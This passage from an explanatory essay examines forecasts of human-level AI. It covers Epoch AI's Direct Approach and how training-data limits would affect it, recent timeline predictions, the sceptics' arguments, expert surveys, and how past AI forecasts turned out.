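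### From loss to a date

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, set out a method that Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. They start from the idea that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model must be at least as good at science as the people who wrote the real ones. The method estimates how low the loss must be for that to happen:

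1. Subtract the irreducible loss from the model's loss. The remainder is the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text.
2. Let the judge start at even odds and read until 90% sure. That means odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2, so the judge needs roughly 2.2 divided by the reducible loss, in tokens.
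3. Multiply by a "slowdown" factor, because human judges miss most of the evidence. Epoch's median guess is 53.
4. Choose a length of text that would matter. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens.
5. Use the scaling law to find the compute that brings the loss low enough for a text of that length.

The model in the earlier example, with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, has a reducible loss of 0.064. An ideal judge would therefore identify its writing after about 34 tokens, and a human expert after about 1,800 tokens, or 1,400 words.

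*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* explains that halving the reducible loss doubles the time the judge needs to tell the model from a human. Under the refitted text formula, halving the loss takes about seven times the data and seven times the parameters, or 49 times the compute. The table applies the formula to a typical paper and to the two ends of Epoch's 80% range for the length that matters.

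| Text the judge must read | Reducible loss | Training compute (operations) | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 0.058 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion tokens |
| 5,600 tokens (a scientific paper) | 0.021 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 320 trillion tokens |
| 222,000 tokens (a long book) | 0.0005 | 4 × 10³⁷ | 7.5 million trillion tokens |

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* forecasts when transformative AI will arrive by combining an estimate of the compute required with trends in spending, chips and algorithms. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The median date was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch warned that these figures came from extending trends and did not represent its researchers' overall views.

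The range is wide partly because some of the inputs are guesses. The slowdown factor came from a poll of Epoch's staff, whose answers implied a 70% chance that it lies between about 10 and 290. Under the refitted formula, moving from one end of that range to the other changes the compute needed for a given length by a factor of about 170 million. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the factor by having volunteers read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it.

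They also intended the method to give an upper limit, since a machine can be very good at a task without doing it as a person would. A Go program, for instance, can beat people while playing in a recognisably different way. AI's progress since 2023 supports this caution. It became very strong at mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not they look like a mathematician's work.

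### If the text runs out, or isn't enough

According to *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Epoch's method assumes, among other things, that performance will keep improving as current scaling laws predict. That improvement requires data to grow along with the models, and Epoch's forecast does not include a limit on data.

Such a limit on data would also limit how long a model's writing could pass as human. If a developer trained on the whole effective stock of public text, about 300 trillion tokens, using a model so large that its size no longer added to the loss, the limited data would still leave a reducible loss of about 0.011. A human judge would then identify the model's writing after about 11,000 tokens, and extra compute would not change that. The model could pass as human when writing a scientific paper but not a book. A method that got five times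 as much out of the same text would raise the threshold only to about 20,000 tokens.

These figures use the refitted constants. Epoch used approximately the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had published. With those, matching a scientific paper would take about 19,000 trillion tokens, over 60 times the effective stock. Epoch's forecast would have been very different if it had included a limit on text.

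The method can also fail if text leaves out some of what people can do. A model that imitates text perfectly could write a convincing guide to folding shirts and still be unable to fold one. Barnett and Besiroglu say their approach works for any task in which a model predicts a sequence, so in principle a forecaster could apply it to robot movements. But the forecaster would need a scaling law for robot data with a known irreducible loss. The nearly perfect curve that Zheng and colleagues fitted to human hand movements has no lower limit on loss.

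Even for text, the irreducible loss is a doubtful benchmark for human-level performance. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that it describes the best that one type of model can do on one set of training data, and has no necessary connection with human level. If so, a judge might still be able to tell a model's text from a human's after the model had reached the irreducible loss. The estimate of the irreducible loss is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.03, which is larger than the reducible loss of 0.021 needed for a scientific paper.

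Forecasts of this kind often leave out data. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation could affect the economy, also relies on "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Its developers omitted data availability because they judged that few factors predict AI progress as well as compute does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, counts data as one of three inputs that drive progress, along with compute and algorithms.

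### Current forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project (the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario), also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. They calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, then extend several trends. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives a date in the second half of 2027. Extending staff members' reports of how much AI speeds up their work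 gives mid-2028.

None of these methods uses the supply of training data as an input. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the group's main model, which also leaves it out and estimates how much effective compute it would take to automate coding. Leaving out data is defensible for a short forecast, because the trends already reflect any shortage that is slowing progress, but it would be a mistake if the shortage suddenly got worse. The forecast also concerns the automation of work done on computers, so a lack of robot recordings need not delay that automation. If the forecast is right, AI will be able to do office work long before anyone has recorded 100,000 years of robot data.

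The group's latest revision was large. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 was below 4% in even its most aggressive model. The revision could mean that progress has accelerated, or that a forecast so sensitive to one uncertain estimate will soon change again.

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, in 2028 or 2029, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years. His reported remarks don't specify how much data AGI would need. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) adds that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome, so his forecast isn't based on scaling alone.

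Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. He gave 2028 as his even-odds date as early as 2011, long before anyone had measured a scaling law for large language models, so that earlier forecast can't have depended on today's estimates of text or robot data.

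### The case against relying on scale

Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing world models that learn from video and other sensory data, though LeCun thinks this will take new methods as well as new data. If AMI Labs succeeds, that would be evidence for using real-world data, but it would not show that current methods could have done the same with more of it.

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said that AI had reached "peak data". Computing power keeps growing, he argued, but there is only one internet. He concluded that pretraining as developers knew it would end, and suggested agents, synthetic data and longer reasoning as possible replacements.

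In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that models also generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at contests, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career and thinks current models resemble the first.

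The second argument, that models generalise poorly, is the more serious one for anyone collecting real-world data. Video could help make up for a lack of text, but if models generalise poorly, a million more hours of recordings may only give them more practice at the recorded tasks. The robot experiments partly support Sutskever, since the Tsinghua-led team found that repetition soon stopped helping. But π0.7 folded shirts with a robot new to that task, which shows that varied data does produce some generalisation.

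In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree with the shortest forecasts for another reason. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. They also think organisations and institutions will determine how fast AI changes society. For example, AI may design drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them.

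This is mostly a claim about AI's effects, so it is compatible with human-level AI arriving soon. It does suggest that some important data, such as the results of a drug trial that hasn't been run yet, can't come from recording what people already do.

### What surveys have asked

The survey result closest to the claim that more data will be enough for human-level AI comes from the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers. The society surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. Of those who answered the relevant question, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

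The survey shows that many researchers doubted that scale was enough, but not what they thought was missing. Some may have had physical experience in mind, others reasoning or memory. The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. A respondent thinking of pretraining on text could have answered "unlikely" and still expected the combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning to succeed. The survey also predates most of the recent progress in mathematics.

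AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received 2,778 responses from researchers who had published at leading conferences, a response rate of 15%. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", while others were asked the same about every occupation. Both questions include physical work.

| Question | Responses | Year with a 50% chance |
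|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,714 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2116 |

These answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The answers also depended on how the question was phrased. Among researchers asked about tasks, those who named a year for a given probability predicted a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a given year predicted a 50% chance within 34 years. A difference of a few years between two surveys may therefore reflect only the wording.

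AI Impacts also asked researchers how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs, including the effort put into making training datasets larger and more available. They thought slower declines in the cost of computing would have reduced progress most, and less researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it least. Data came in between, and on average respondents considered all five important. But the question was about the past, when there was plenty of unused text, and it didn't distinguish text from video or robot recordings.

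The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to estimate what share of the panel would later say that a "rapid" scenario most closely matched AI progress by 2030. Their average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but an expert could be certain that progress would be slow and still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording after criticism.

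### How past predictions turned out

In the past two years, most forecasters underestimated AI progress on tasks done with a computer. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI researchers did better but were also too pessimistic. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

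Forecasts about cars, hospitals and robots have tended to be too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses, all too optimistic. One of the four was that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The sample is tiny, and the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its results are a poor guide to forecasters in general.

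| Prediction | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Musk, in 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | First rides without an employee in the car in January 2026 |

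Robots have followed the same pattern as cars. In January 2025, Musk expected Tesla to build several thousand of its Optimus humanoids that year. A year later, he said the robots were still not doing any significant amount of work in Tesla's factories.

Sceptics have also made specific predictions that failed. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves with the table when somebody pushes it, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. By 2023, language models could correctly say what happens to the object. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that models trained only on text can learn a good deal about reasoning over a scene. Answering correctly is still a long way from being able to move the table without spilling anything, which is closer to LeCun's main concern.

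Predictions about data running out have a mixed record. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024, an estimate they later revised. Sutskever was partly right about pretraining, since the largest disclosed text datasets have hardly grown since early 2025. But "peak data" did not mean the end of AI progress, because developers found other ways to improve their models, which Sutskever had said they would look for.

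Accurate short-term forecasts don't show who is right about human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. This is weak evidence about robots, because the scenario was mostly about AI automating coding and research.

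Expert opinion is useful on questions that experiments haven't answered, such as how quickly companies will find a substitute for scarce data. Experts can also point out obstacles that a fitted curve leaves out, as Sutskever did. But neither the AAAI nor AI Impacts asked whether training on video would improve reasoning outside physical tasks, and a survey couldn't settle that question. It would be more useful to ask experts to predict the result of a specific experiment, such as training leading-scale models with and without video, a comparison nobody has yet published. Checking their predictions against the result would show whose opinions about data deserve more weight.
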